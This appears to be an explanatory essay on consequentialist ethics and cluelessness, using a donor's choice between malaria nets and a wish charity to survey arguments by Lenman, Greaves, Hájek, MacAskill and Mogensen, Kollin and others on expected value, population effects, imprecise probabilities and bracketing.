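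Recklessness also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, above any finite benefit, so tiny chances of infinite benefits would decide nearly every choice. Every position here has some consequence that is very hard to believe, and Tarsney's is probably the easiest to accept. In practice, a stated chance of one in a trillion is usually a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and it is doubtful whether such guesses should be given a number at all. The donor's one-in-four risk of saving nobody is far larger than these chances, and it gives no reason to abandon expected value.

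### What an act nobody did would have led to

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, denies an assumption both sides have made so far, that each option has results, known or unknown. Only the act a person actually does has consequences, so a utilitarian who compares acts by their results must be talking about what the other acts would have led to. Hájek argues that there is usually no fact about what they would have led to.

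Suppose someone helps an old lady across the road instead of going to the pub. Hájek thinks it is false to say that, had they gone to the pub, the next coin tossed there would have landed heads, because it might have landed tails. The same goes for claims about which lottery ticket would have won or which sperm would have reached an egg. Each new child would have changed later events, so on this view there is no fact about how the following centuries would have gone.

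Even if the laws of nature fix everything in advance, people can't control their actions precisely enough to choose between some very different outcomes. "Going to the pub" could mean arriving 17 milliseconds past a given second or 18, and the difference could change who is born. Someone who knew that 17 would lead to a golden age and 18 to a tyranny still couldn't time their steps that finely.

Some philosophers reply that there is a fact about what every unchosen act would have led to, although nobody can know it. Hájek answers that a prediction about a coin comes true or false when the coin lands, but nothing in the world could make it true that an untossed coin would have landed heads.

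The objection is weaker for near and simple results. It is natural to say that the wrong drug would have killed John, and Hájek concedes that his doubts about even such claims go against common sense. But the objection is strong for W, which adds up well-being over all time. If it is correct, W has no value for the acts the donor turns down, and no act is right in the objectivist's sense.

Hájek's remedy is to state the theory in terms of probabilities. If a psychopath wires a doomsday device to a coin, the one-in-two chance that billions would die is enough to make the act terrible, even though it isn't true that they would die, since the coin might land tails. Acts that nobody performs also have chances of leading to particular outcomes, and small details hardly affect those chances. When balls are dropped through a board studded with pegs, nobody can predict where any one ball will land,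 but moving the release point to the left shifts the whole heap to the left. Hájek thinks that giving to Oxfam and going on a killing spree differ in the same way, whatever their detailed consequences would be. He accepts that in harder cases people's probabilities may be too vague to show which act has the higher expected well-being.

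## Whether effects nobody can foresee cancel out

The donor's figures, 132 points for the nets and 7 for the wish, cover only foreseeable effects, such as the extra years of a child's life. The total W also includes every other effect of the gift on anyone's well-being, however far in the future. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, that these later effects are so large and so hard to predict that consequentialists cannot tell right acts from wrong ones. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

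Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes Lenman's main example. Around 100 BCE, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so if Richard had killed her too, Hitler would never have lived. Philosophers also tell the story with a doctor who saves the woman's life. This version makes the problem clearer, because ordinarily nobody would doubt that the doctor acted well.

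Angie need not be special. A hundred generations back, Hitler's family tree has 2¹⁰⁰ places, about 10³⁰. That is far more than the number of people then alive, so many of them must each fill many places. Shiller infers that most people of that time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the argument in nine steps, which run roughly as follows:

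1. Acts that change who is born usually have massive consequences that nobody can foresee.
2. Many of the most important acts change who is born, and so do a very large number of trivial ones.
3. The foreseeable consequences of all these acts are therefore a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
4. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If they are correct, nobody can tell whether most of the important things people do are right.
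6. Hitler changed who was born on a vast scale by starting the Holocaust.
7. So if consequentialists are correct, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
8. But everybody can tell that Hitler acted wrongly.
9. Consequentialism is therefore false.

Most replies reject step 3 or step 4.

### How a drive to the shop changes who is born

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) shows how step 2 applies even to a drive to the supermarket. The trip slows some drivers and lets others through sooner, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. About 200 million sperm compete to reach the egg, and a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one gets there, and so who is born.

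If people live for about 28,000 days and have one child each on average, a drive that changes the timing of 1,000 people's day has very roughly a 1-in-28 chance of changing a conception that day. MacAskill and Mogensen use a more cautious figure, but add that a small delay also changes the timing of the days that follow. If the drive slightly alters the timing of the rest of those people's lives, it will almost certainly change who some of their children are.

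The new child then delays other people, marries someone and has children, none of which would have happened without the drive. Shiller estimates that the number of changed people at least doubles with each generation, so one changed child leads to 1,024 changed people ten generations later. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand kill somebody. If those 1,024 people drive as Americans do now, they will have about 11 fatal crashes. The people who would have lived instead would also have had about 11, but with different victims.

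### Do the effects fade?

The philosopher G. E. Moore saw this problem in 1903. He suggested, without much confidence, that an act's effects become negligible as they spread, so the difference between two acts' immediate effects usually determines which is better. In 1973 the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart compared remote effects to "the furthermost ripples on a pond".

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that the effects of an act grow over time because it changes who is born. Suppose someone pauses on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The number of people who exist because of that pause rises with every generation. The difference between what one child does in a lifetime and what another would have done usually matters more than the old lady's safe crossing.

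Shiller defends a different version of Moore's suggestion, dropping Lenman's assumption that each act leads to one definite future. If some events are truly a matter of chance, an act leads to a spread of possible futures, and after enough time the spread may look much the same whatever anybody did. Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. A player tosses one of them repeatedly and switches coins whenever a toss goes against the coin's bias. If the player starts with the heads coin, the chance of heads is 98% on the first toss, 83% on the tenth, 56% on the fiftieth and 51% on the hundredth, by which point the choice of starting coin hardly affects the odds.

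In the same way, Richard's mercy raised the chance that Hitler himself would be born, but it may barely have changed the chance that some genocidal dictator would come to power in the twentieth century. This is good reason to think that, whichever of two routine acts someone chooses, the odds of a good or bad future soon become nearly the same. It doesn't save Moore and Smart's argument, because who actually lives and dies may still differ enormously even if the odds even out. Shiller also allows that a few special acts may change the odds for a very long time.

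### Do the good and bad effects cancel?

Another reply is that the later effects are large but will balance, good against bad. According to Greaves, the economist Tyler Cowen thought this a sufficient answer at least for big actions. The mathematics of random walks shows why it fails. Imagine someone who tosses a coin before every step and walks forward on heads and back on tails. After *n* steps, the walker is typically about √*n* steps from the start. Effects of one point each, equally likely to be good or bad, add up in the same way:

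| Number of independent effects | Typical net effect | Net effect as a share of all the effects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The share shrinks, which may be why people expect the effects to cancel, but the amount keeps growing.

On the figures so far, the nets are 125 points better than the wish. Suppose the choice also has a million later effects of one point each, each equally likely to favour either gift. Together, those effects will typically favour one gift by about 1,000 points, eight times the nets' advantage. The nets then have only about a 55% chance of turning out better overall, and with 100 million such effects the chance is 50.5%. Greaves therefore accepts Lenman's claim that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

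### Cancelling in expectation

Greaves rejects step 4 instead, and judges acts by their expected well-being. An effect equally likely to add or subtract a point adds nothing on average, so a million such effects leave the nets' expected advantage at exactly 125 points.

Real effects are more complicated than coin tosses, but Greaves argues that the same reasoning applies. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so could not helping her. Since there is no reason to think either is more likely, a reasonable person gives them the same probability, and the possible dictator doesn't affect which act has the higher expected well-being. Greaves uses the term "simple cluelessness" for cases like this, where nothing suggests that the unforeseeable effects favour one act over the other.

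An expected gain of 125 points is a reason to choose the nets even though the chance that they turn out better is barely above half. Suppose two sealed envelopes each hold a random sum of up to a million dollars, and someone adds $125 to one of them. The chance that this envelope holds more is also barely above half, but anyone would still take it. Lenman's image of a drop in the ocean is misleading because the foreseeable benefit is the same size however large the unforeseeable effects are. MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same reply about saving a life, which is worth no less when other lives are also at stake.

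Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, objects that Greaves's test for simple cluelessness is too strict. Someone who helps the old lady is more likely to become her friend, or to fall in love with her son, than someone who walks past, so the probabilities of many later events differ between the two acts. Friederich requires only that nobody has any reason to think the unforeseeable effects of one act would be substantially better. This weaker test is sensible, and the donor's case needs it too, because buying nets makes some later events slightly more likely than paying for a wish does.

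Friederich gives another reason to ignore such effects. A light switch turns on a lamp in almost any circumstances, whereas helping the old lady leads to the birth of a particular child, Max, only if countless other things happen exactly as they did. Friederich thinks it arbitrary to single out one of those things as the cause of Max's existence, and concludes that nobody is responsible for it. This is less convincing for a utilitarian, who asks what difference an act makes and doesn't need it to be the only cause. Friederich's own example of a traveller at an unmarked fork also suggests that what matters is the evidence we have, not how reliably an act causes its effects. Whether she catches her boat depends very reliably on which road she takes, but she has no reason to favour either because her evidence about them is the same.

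A simpler way to avoid step 3 is to count fewer things as consequences, for example by leaving out whatever happens through other people's free choices. The objection in the MIT notes is that the reasons for giving to famine relief don't seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine.

### Lenman's attack on the principle of indifference

Lenman replied that equal probabilities need a justification, and that the only one available is the principle of indifference. According to this principle, someone who has no more evidence for one possibility than for another should give both the same probability. Many philosophers think it is false because it gives contradictory answers.

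Greaves illustrates the problem with a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. The chance that it is red is one in two if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one in five if they are red, green, blue, yellow and some other colour. The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose we know only that a car took between one and two minutes to drive a mile, so its average speed was between 30 and 60 miles an hour. Treating every time in that range as equally likely gives an even chance that the car averaged more than 40 miles an hour. Treating every speed as equally likely gives an even chance that it averaged more than 45, which contradicts the first result.

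Greaves answers that these puzzles refute only an unrestricted version of the principle. Everybody uses some form of it. Someone who knows nothing about a coin except that it has two sides should surely think heads and tails equally likely. Medical researchers commonly start by assuming that they have no reason to favour any answer, and without some such assumption patients would have no grounds for trusting a test result. The old lady's case also avoids the difficulty with the book, because it involves only two stories, which are mirror images of each other. Greaves admits that nobody has yet worked out exactly where the principle holds. But a person who rejects it completely could not criticise someone who was 90% sure, for no reason, that helping old ladies produces dictators.

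Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes more to Lenman but still rejects his objection. She agrees that nobody can give an independent defence of the principle, but argues that practical reasoning is impossible without it. For example, a person planning a holiday ignores the remote chance that the trip will ruin their life in some unpredictable way, because staying at home might ruin it too. Mason compares the principle to induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, which people also rely on without being able to prove that it works. If she is right, all practical reasoning depends on the principle, so consequentialists have no special problem.

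The philosopher Joanna Burch-Brown used statistics to reply. As Shiller summarises her argument, a single act may have massive and unpredictable effects, but people can still know something about the typical effects of a type of act. In the donor's example, if 100 donors all buy nets instead of wishes, the foreseeable advantage is 12,500 points, while the later effects of all 100 gifts, a million for each, typically add up to a net 10,000 in one direction or the other. The chance that the nets do more good overall rises from 55% to about 89%. With 1,000 donors it is above 99.9%. These figures depend on how much the later effects matter. If each gift has 100 million of them, it takes 10,000 donors to reach 89%. The figures also depend on the effects of different gifts being independent, which they aren't if saving lives pushes the future in some consistent direction.

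Richard Yetter Chappell, a utilitarian philosopher, thinks no principle is necessary. In his view, saving a child has an expected value of one life, and the possibility that the child's descendants include a tyrant doesn't change that figure unless somebody shows that a tyrant is more likely if the child lives. He is right to put the burden of proof on those who would revise the figure. But a donor who leaves unforeseeable effects out of the sum is in practice treating them as balanced, so Chappell's answer is much the same as Greaves's.

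### Must a moral theory give guidance?

Lenman also doubted that consequentialists are entitled to use expected well-being. If only actual results matter, the reason to follow expected well-being must be that doing so leads to better actual results, and a clueless person cannot know that. This doesn't trouble prospectivists, who hold that the expected result is what makes an act right. An objectivist can point to Burch-Brown's argument, which gives some reason to think people who follow expected well-being will do better over many choices.

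This assumes that a correct moral theory must be able to guide people, which Chappell denies. Suppose someone has to pull a lever to the left or the right, and knows only that the fate of the world depends on which. No theory can help them choose, but it would be absurd to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter. Chappell argues that people have to settle what matters before asking whether they can find out how to bring it about, and that being unable to find out is no evidence about what matters. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, makes a similar point by comparison with scepticism. Nobody can prove that the physical world isn't an illusion, yet few people take this as a reason to stop believing in it.

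This defence is enough to show that the theory isn't false. But if cluelessness were total, the theory could be true and still be useless in practice, because nobody could use it to decide what to do. The argument from expected well-being makes the theory usable.

Lenman proposed that people should ordinarily not regard unforeseeable effects as a moral concern. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it is hard to say which effects are unforeseeable. Suppose an effect counts as unforeseeable if its probability is below some threshold. Suppose also that pressing a button would give someone a small benefit, but with a chance just below the threshold of killing one person. If they then learned that the button had the same chance of killing a million people instead, they should clearly reconsider pressing it. No single threshold can therefore separate the effects that matter from those that don't.

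### Paralysis for those who forbid harm

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that moralities with firm rules against harming people face a worse problem than utilitarianism does, so cluelessness is not a reason to prefer them. They target the combination of two common beliefs, that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it and that the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give someone an equal benefit.

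They imagine a box containing a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who shakes it gains $1. If the total is below average, a stranger's life is saved, and otherwise a stranger dies. People who hold the two beliefs would refuse to shake the box, since saving one person doesn't make up for killing another. But a drive to the supermarket is like shaking the box many times, because in the example above it leads to about 11 fatal crashes and prevents about 11. If each crash kills one person, and a death that someone causes counts twice as much as one they prevent, the drive scores −22 + 11, or −11 lives, which the groceries can't outweigh.

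Staying at home also changes who is born, but MacAskill and Mogensen think its remote effects mostly count as things the person allows. Someone who accepts the two beliefs should therefore do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the beliefs.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider several ways out. One is to deny that people do harm when the harm comes through somebody else's free choice, but an arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator can't escape blame that way. Another is that the driver makes nobody worse off in expectation, because the trip is as likely to help any particular person as to harm them. They reply with the example of an ambulance whose computer will run over one pedestrian whenever that saves more patients. Everyone in town might be safer on average with this ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think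 it would be wrong for the town to use it. This answer isn't decisive, because a defender of the rules could treat the two cases differently. The town knows in advance exactly how its ambulance will kill people, while a driver who goes out for milk has no such knowledge.

It is also not certain that keeping still always counts as allowing harm. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, and the first lies there until the second suffocates, the first has done more than let it happen. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, but are not totally confident.

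They favour escaping this problem by acting for the sake of the far future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Such acts also have long-term expected benefits, which may be large enough to outweigh the harms. But on this view a person would be permitted to do almost nothing else, so believers in firm moral rules could no longer object that utilitarians ask too much.

Utilitarians avoid paralysis because they give equal weight to harms and benefits, and to doing harm and allowing it. But this also means that, in the dice case, a utilitarian who thought the two results equally likely would shake the box for the dollar, which most people would find hard to accept.

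### How far ahead people can predict

Expected well-being can guide people only as far as they can make informed predictions, and there is only a little evidence on how far that is. In 2023 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The experts had predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, slow-moving matters that should be easier to forecast. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

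Careful forecasters can therefore know something useful about some questions 25 years ahead, but a child saved by a bed net may live for another 60 years. A similar test of forecasts a century ahead would need probabilities from the 1920s, when experts rarely wrote them down.

Christian Tarsney has modelled what this means for attempts to improve the far future. Someone may improve the world, but each year there is some chance that an unrelated event will wipe out the difference. In the simplest version of the model, this chance, *r*, limits the benefit just as a constant yearly risk of extinction does. The improvement is worth about 1 ÷ *r* years of benefit, or 100 years if *r* is 1%.

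Uncertainty about *r* matters more than the best guess. Suppose someone is almost sure that *r* is 1% but allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is one in ten million. The expected benefit is then about 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 10,000,000, or roughly 10,100 years' worth, with 99% of it coming from the unlikely case. Tarsney concludes that the argument for focusing on the far future is robust for people who simply maximise expected well-being, but that under some plausible assumptions about the world it depends on their being willing to act on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

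## Choosing when the long-run effects point both ways

For someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the road, the unforeseeable effects give no reason to favour either choice. Distributing malaria nets is harder to judge because saving lives can change the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would help later generations and that it would hurt them.

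Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. On the definition that Friederich quotes, two acts are a case of it when three things hold:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other.
2. There are also some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

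Friederich's everyday example is a couple deciding whether to have children. Children might give them a sense of purpose or years of money worries. The couple know from other families that both happen, but they may have no idea which will matter more.

Nets fit all three conditions. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, note that a larger population might speed up economic growth and technology, but might also damage the environment, use up resources or make politics less stable. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that having private donors pay for nets in place of local health services may have political effects that are hard to measure. There is no agreed method for weighing these effects.

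### Does saving a child lead to more people?

Saving a child's life does not always add a person to the population. Parents who lose a child often have another, and parents who fear losing one may have more children than they otherwise would.

In a 2014 research review for GiveWell, David Roodman concluded that where couples already limit the size of their families, each life saved leads to nearly one fewer birth, so the population hardly changes. In places such as Niger and Mali, where couples limit births much less, Roodman thought the reduction was more likely to be a third to a half of a birth. The main cause there is biological, because breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy and a mother whose baby dies tends to conceive sooner. The evidence is hard to interpret because child deaths usually fall while incomes and schooling rise, and these also lower birth rates.

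On the total view this matters a great deal, because a birth that doesn't happen is a good life lost. Of the 132 points that the donor's $7,500 gains by buying nets, 108 come from the 0.9 of a young child it saves. Suppose that a brother or sister who is never born would have had a life worth 120 points, the same as the saved child's:

| Births forgone per young child saved | Extra people among the young | Points from the nets |
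|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 132 |
| One third | 0.6 | 96 |
| One half | 0.45 | 78 |
| 1 | 0 | 24 |

If parents forgo one birth for each child saved, the nets lose most of their advantage but still do more than three times as much good as the wish, which adds 7 points. The wish does more good only if parents forgo more than about 1.16 births per child saved. On a person-affecting view, the missing births don't count, so the nets keep all 132 points.

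This covers only the saved children and their possible siblings. If fewer births are forgone than lives are saved, the population grows a little, and the extra people affect everybody else. Suppose running out of some vital resource would deprive ten billion people of one point of well-being a year for a century, or a trillion points in all. The nets' 125-point lead over the wish would then vanish if the gift raised the chance of that disaster by 1 in 8 billion. One extra person adds about 1 part in 8 billion to the world's population, so the donor can't dismiss the added risk as obviously too small to matter.

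Friederich thinks donors can answer this worry by studying it. In the twentieth century, William Vogt and Paul Ehrlich warned that growing populations would bring ecological collapse. Since then, life expectancy has risen, child deaths and extreme poverty have fallen, and better farming has helped prevent the famines they predicted. GiveWell has also looked for harmful side effects of the nets, such as insecticide resistance, damage to local markets for nets, and skilled workers leaving more urgent jobs. It concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits.

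This is good evidence against the gloomiest forecasts and a reason to lean towards the nets. But it covers only the past few decades, and it doesn't show whether an extra person today makes life better or worse for people in 2200. Friederich's method works best for side effects that show up soon enough to measure.

### A range instead of a number

To work out expected well-being, the donor needs a probability for each outcome. But they might have no reason to choose 0.5 over 0.4 or 0.62 as the probability that a slightly larger population in Guinea will leave the world better off in 2200.

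With imprecise probabilities, a person's state of belief is a set of probabilities, often a range such as 0.3 to 0.8, that contains every value the evidence allows. Kollin and colleagues argue that a single number would be arbitrary and that a wide range is a more accurate response to thin evidence.

We can test whether two options are exactly balanced or just hard to compare by slightly improving one and seeing if that settles the choice. An extra $125 settled the choice between the two sealed envelopes. But a donor who is torn between nets and a wish because of their long-run effects would still be torn if a sponsor added $125 to the gift for nets, which suggests the two options were not exactly balanced.

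Kollin and colleagues put the donor's choice into a simple model with invented numbers. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10, and granting a wish is worth 1. People in the future get 50 if resources last and −100 if they run out:

| | Resources run out | Resources last |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Wish | 1 − 100 = −99 | 1 + 50 = 51 |

The nets are 9 points better than the wish in each column. The only argument for the wish is that the nets might make resources more likely to run out. If the donor pays for the wish, the chance that resources run out is 0.3, so the expected value is 0.3 × (−99) + 0.7 × 51 = 6. If the donor buys nets, the chance, *p*, could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, and the expected value is 60 − 150*p*, which falls from 15 to −60 as *p* rises across that range.

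The two gifts are equally good when *p* is 0.36. The nets' 9-point advantage is 6% of the 150 points at stake for the future, so it offsets an increase in risk of up to six percentage points.

The model is biased against the nets, because in it they can raise the risk of depletion but never lower it. If the probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, the nets would be worth from 45 down to −15, so the comparison would still be unsettled. If it ranged from 0.25 to 0.35, they would be worth from 22.5 down to 7.5, so they would be the better choice throughout the range.

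### What different rules recommend

A donor with a range of probabilities can't just maximise expected well-being, because there is a different expected value for each probability. Four rules for choosing give three different answers in this model:

| Rule | Nets | Wish | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one best guess (here the midpoint, 0.55) | −22.5 | 6 | Wish |
| Compare the worst expected values | −60 | 6 | Wish |
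| Maximality | −60 to 15 | 6 | Either |
| Bracketing | 10 | 1 | Nets |

When people act on a best guess, the right choice depends on its exact value. Someone whose best guess is 0.35 should buy nets, and someone whose best guess is 0.37 should pay for the wish.

Comparing the worst expected values is very cautious. It would favour the wish even if the range ran only from 0.3 to 0.37, over which the value of the nets falls from 15 to 4.5. It also makes the choice depend on one end of the range, which is usually the part people are least sure how to set.

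Maximality allows an option unless some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. The nets are better at probabilities below 0.36 and worse above it, so the donor may choose either option. The rule's main attraction is that it doesn't create a preference where the evidence supports none.

Maximality can be too permissive when there are more than two options. Suppose one programme will save ten people if a certain claim is true, another will save ten if the claim is false, and a cautious programme will save one person for certain. The chance that the claim is true could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. Each gamble saves only 0.5 people on average at one end of the range, so neither beats the cautious programme at every probability, and maximality allows all three. But the cautious programme is never the best choice, because at any probability one of the gambles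 saves at least five people on average.

Mogensen knows about this problem but thinks the rival rules have problems at least as serious, and that maximality therefore can't be ruled out. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen infers that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer nets to wishes or wishes to nets. Mogensen concludes that no compelling theory of choice gives the far future serious weight, accounts for how deep the uncertainty goes and still supports the usual rankings of charities. Mogensen offers this as a challenge and does not claim that nobody can meet it.

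### Replies to Mogensen

Some critics reject the ranges. The philosopher Jennifer Carr argues that they are as arbitrary as single numbers, since a donor who can't defend 0.55 can't defend 0.3 and 0.8 as the exact ends of a range. Carr thinks people should keep single probabilities and admit that they are unsure which ones the evidence supports. Kollin and colleagues answer that calling exact probabilities arbitrary and then demanding exact weights for each of them is close to incoherent. Carr is right about the ends, but in the donor's case their exact position matters only if they fall near 0.36. A range of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 leaves the choice unsettled whatever its exact upper end.

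*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) discusses the same two charities. A fragile probability is a single number that the person expects to change a lot with more evidence or thought. Someone with a fragile probability can act on a best guess and also ask whether it is worth learning more. Suppose the donor treats every value of *p* from 0.3 to 0.8 as equally likely. The best guess is 0.55, so the donor chooses the wish, worth 6. The donor would switch to the nets only after learning that *p* is below 0.36. This has a 12% chance, and the nets would then be worth 10.5 on average, 4.5 more than the wish. Learning the true value of *p* is therefore worth 0.12 × 4.5, or 0.54 points. That is small for one donor but could be large for a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars.

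Another reply is that people don't need to compare total consequences. In 2020 Mogensen and Thorstad argued that it is often rational for clueless people to decide by rules of thumb that simplify or ignore long-run effects. One such rule would be to give to the charity with the best measured results. But a utilitarian wants to know why a rule of thumb should lead to more well-being overall, and if nobody can compare the totals, nobody can check the rule against them.

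Chappell instead starts from the verdict that saving a child does more good than granting a wish, and holds that this is more obvious than the soundness of any argument to the contrary. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a 2026 essay, makes much the same comparison with scepticism as Dorsey did, and adds that people who gave up every belief they couldn't prove to a sceptic would have almost no beliefs left.

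The comparison is a fair warning against demanding proof. But people who believe in the physical world all rely on the same experiences, whereas informed people disagree about whether population growth is good. The reply is strongest for choices such as whether to torture somebody, where almost nobody would accept that either option is permissible. For two charities that both do some good, confidence in the obvious verdict probably comes from the value of the child's life, which everyone already agrees about.

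### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Another approach is to decide based only on the consequences that people can judge. Kollin and colleagues call this bracketing and have worked out two versions.

In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers the people affected one at a time, sets aside anyone for whom it is undetermined which option is better, and adds up the gains and losses of the rest. In the model, the nets are better for the child at risk of malaria and the wish is better for the sick child. It is undetermined which is better for future people, so the donor leaves them out and favours the nets by 10 to 1.

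This version can go badly wrong. Suppose nobody can put any probability at all on a flood, and two options affect three people:

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Bob 10, Cara 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0, Cara 10 |
| Option B | Ann 0, Bob 0, Cara 20 | Ann 0, Bob 20, Cara 0 |

Option A is better for Ann whatever happens. Bob is better off with A if there is a flood and with B if there isn't, and the reverse is true for Cara. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets Bob and Cara aside and chooses A. But total well-being is 11 under A and 20 under B, with or without a flood. Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up version because it picks an option that is certain to produce less well-being in total.

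In top-down bracketing, the donor instead looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined comparison is settled. If the comparisons for those groups favour the same option, the donor chooses it. If they conflict, the rule doesn't rank the options. Here the largest such group is all three people, and the comparison favours option B. In the donation model the largest such group is the two children, and the comparison favours the nets.

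Both versions of bracketing can rank options in a circle. Suppose again that nobody can put a probability on the flood:

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 2, Bob 10 |
| Plan Y | Ann 1, Bob 20 | Ann 1, Bob 2 |
| Plan Z | Ann 0, Bob 10 | Ann 0, Bob 20 |

Between X and Y, it is undetermined which is better for Bob, and Ann does better under X, so X wins. Between Y and Z, it is again undetermined which is better for Bob, and Ann does better under Y, so Y wins. Between Z and X, Bob does better under Z either way and gains more than Ann loses, so Z wins. The ranking is circular because the rule leaves Bob out of the first two comparisons and includes him in the third.

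Critics say that someone with circular rankings will give up value for nothing. Suppose a person has plan X and will get up to three offers to swap it, ending when they accept one. The first offer is a version of X that is slightly worse for everybody, the second is Y, and the third is Z. Reasoning backwards, they would accept Z at the last offer, because they rank Z above X. They would therefore accept Y at the second offer, because they rank Y above Z. Refusing the first offer would then leave them with Y, which they rank below even the slightly worse X. So they accept the worse version of X, when they could have kept X.

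Kollin and colleagues answer that the person should first rule out any plan that involves, at some step, an option whose total is lower on every probability than that of another option they could still get. This rules out the worse version of X, because the person could refuse everything until the last offer and then take Z, which has a higher total with or without a flood. Bracketing then chooses Y over Z, so the person no longer pays for nothing. Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best repair, partly because following it may not lead people to gather information that would settle a comparison.

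For the donor, the more pressing difficulty is how to divide up the people affected. Treating everyone in the future as one beneficiary is convenient but arbitrary. Nets probably help some far-future people and harm others, and if the donor can identify any of these effects individually, the donor has to count them again. The nets also change who will exist, and it is unclear what an option does for someone who would otherwise never live. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time in place of people, which solves the problem of identity but leaves open how large the regions should be.

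### Aiming at the far future

Greaves draws nearly the opposite lesson from complex cluelessness. If long-run effects mostly determine an act's value, donors should choose acts for those effects from the start, rather than buying bed nets and worrying about the long run afterwards. In a 2020 lecture, Greaves recommended work to reduce the risk of human extinction and of permanent dystopias. The hope is that the reasons point mostly one way for such work.

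Friederich doubts that they do. Research on reflecting sunlight away from the earth might limit global warming, but it might also weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions and leave the planet hotter. Cutting nuclear arsenals might make a first strike more tempting by reducing the other side's ability to retaliate. Experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for pandemics might cause a pandemic. Even a campaign to publicise a neglected risk might give somebody the idea of exploiting it.

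These examples show that choosing a long-term goal doesn't avoid complex cluelessness. They don't show that good and bad effects are evenly matched, and Friederich accepts that the stakes may be large enough to justify focusing on the far future. Friederich also points out that researchers can study the side effects of nets in places where people have used them, but have no record of prevented extinctions to examine.

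In their case for strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill considered imprecise probabilities. They wrote that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which $100 spent on reducing the risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives in expectation, about a twenty-fifth of what $100 of bed nets would save at the price they used. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified. They argue that people might be sure that extinction would be terrible and still have no idea whether a particular project makes it more or less likely.

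### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far the donor has at least known what to worry about. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's four co-authors, argues that the worst problem is unawareness, meaning that people have thought of some possible futures only in vague outline and of others not at all. DiGiovanni's 2026 summary of the argument has three premises:

1. **The normative premise.** To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone's well-being, a person needs grounds to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the act seems good by some rule of thumb.
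2. **The conceptual premise.** If the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no grounds to expect the ideal version to rank either act higher, or to rank them equal. They should then neither assign exact expected values nor force themselves to make a best guess.
3. **The empirical premise.** People's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

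DiGiovanni concludes that concern for everyone's well-being never justifies preferring any act to any other.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives two grounds for the empirical premise. One is that each future people can describe covers many very different possible futures. Faster population growth, for example, might mean more inventors or more wars over land. Suppose the inventors would be worth 100 points and the wars −100. If the evidence allows any probability from 20% to 80% for the inventors, with the wars taking the rest, the expected value could be anywhere from −60 to 60. People can describe the possibilities in more detail, but they run out of time and knowledge long before the range is narrow enough to settle the choice.

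The other ground is the "catch-all", meaning all the futures nobody has thought of. The possibilities people have found so far are a biased sample, which makes it hard to estimate the rest from them. People who like to act may notice reasons to act, and anxious people may notice the dangers. What people think of also depends on whom they talk to and what interests them. DiGiovanni thinks nobody can say how far these biases tilt the sample, or in which direction.

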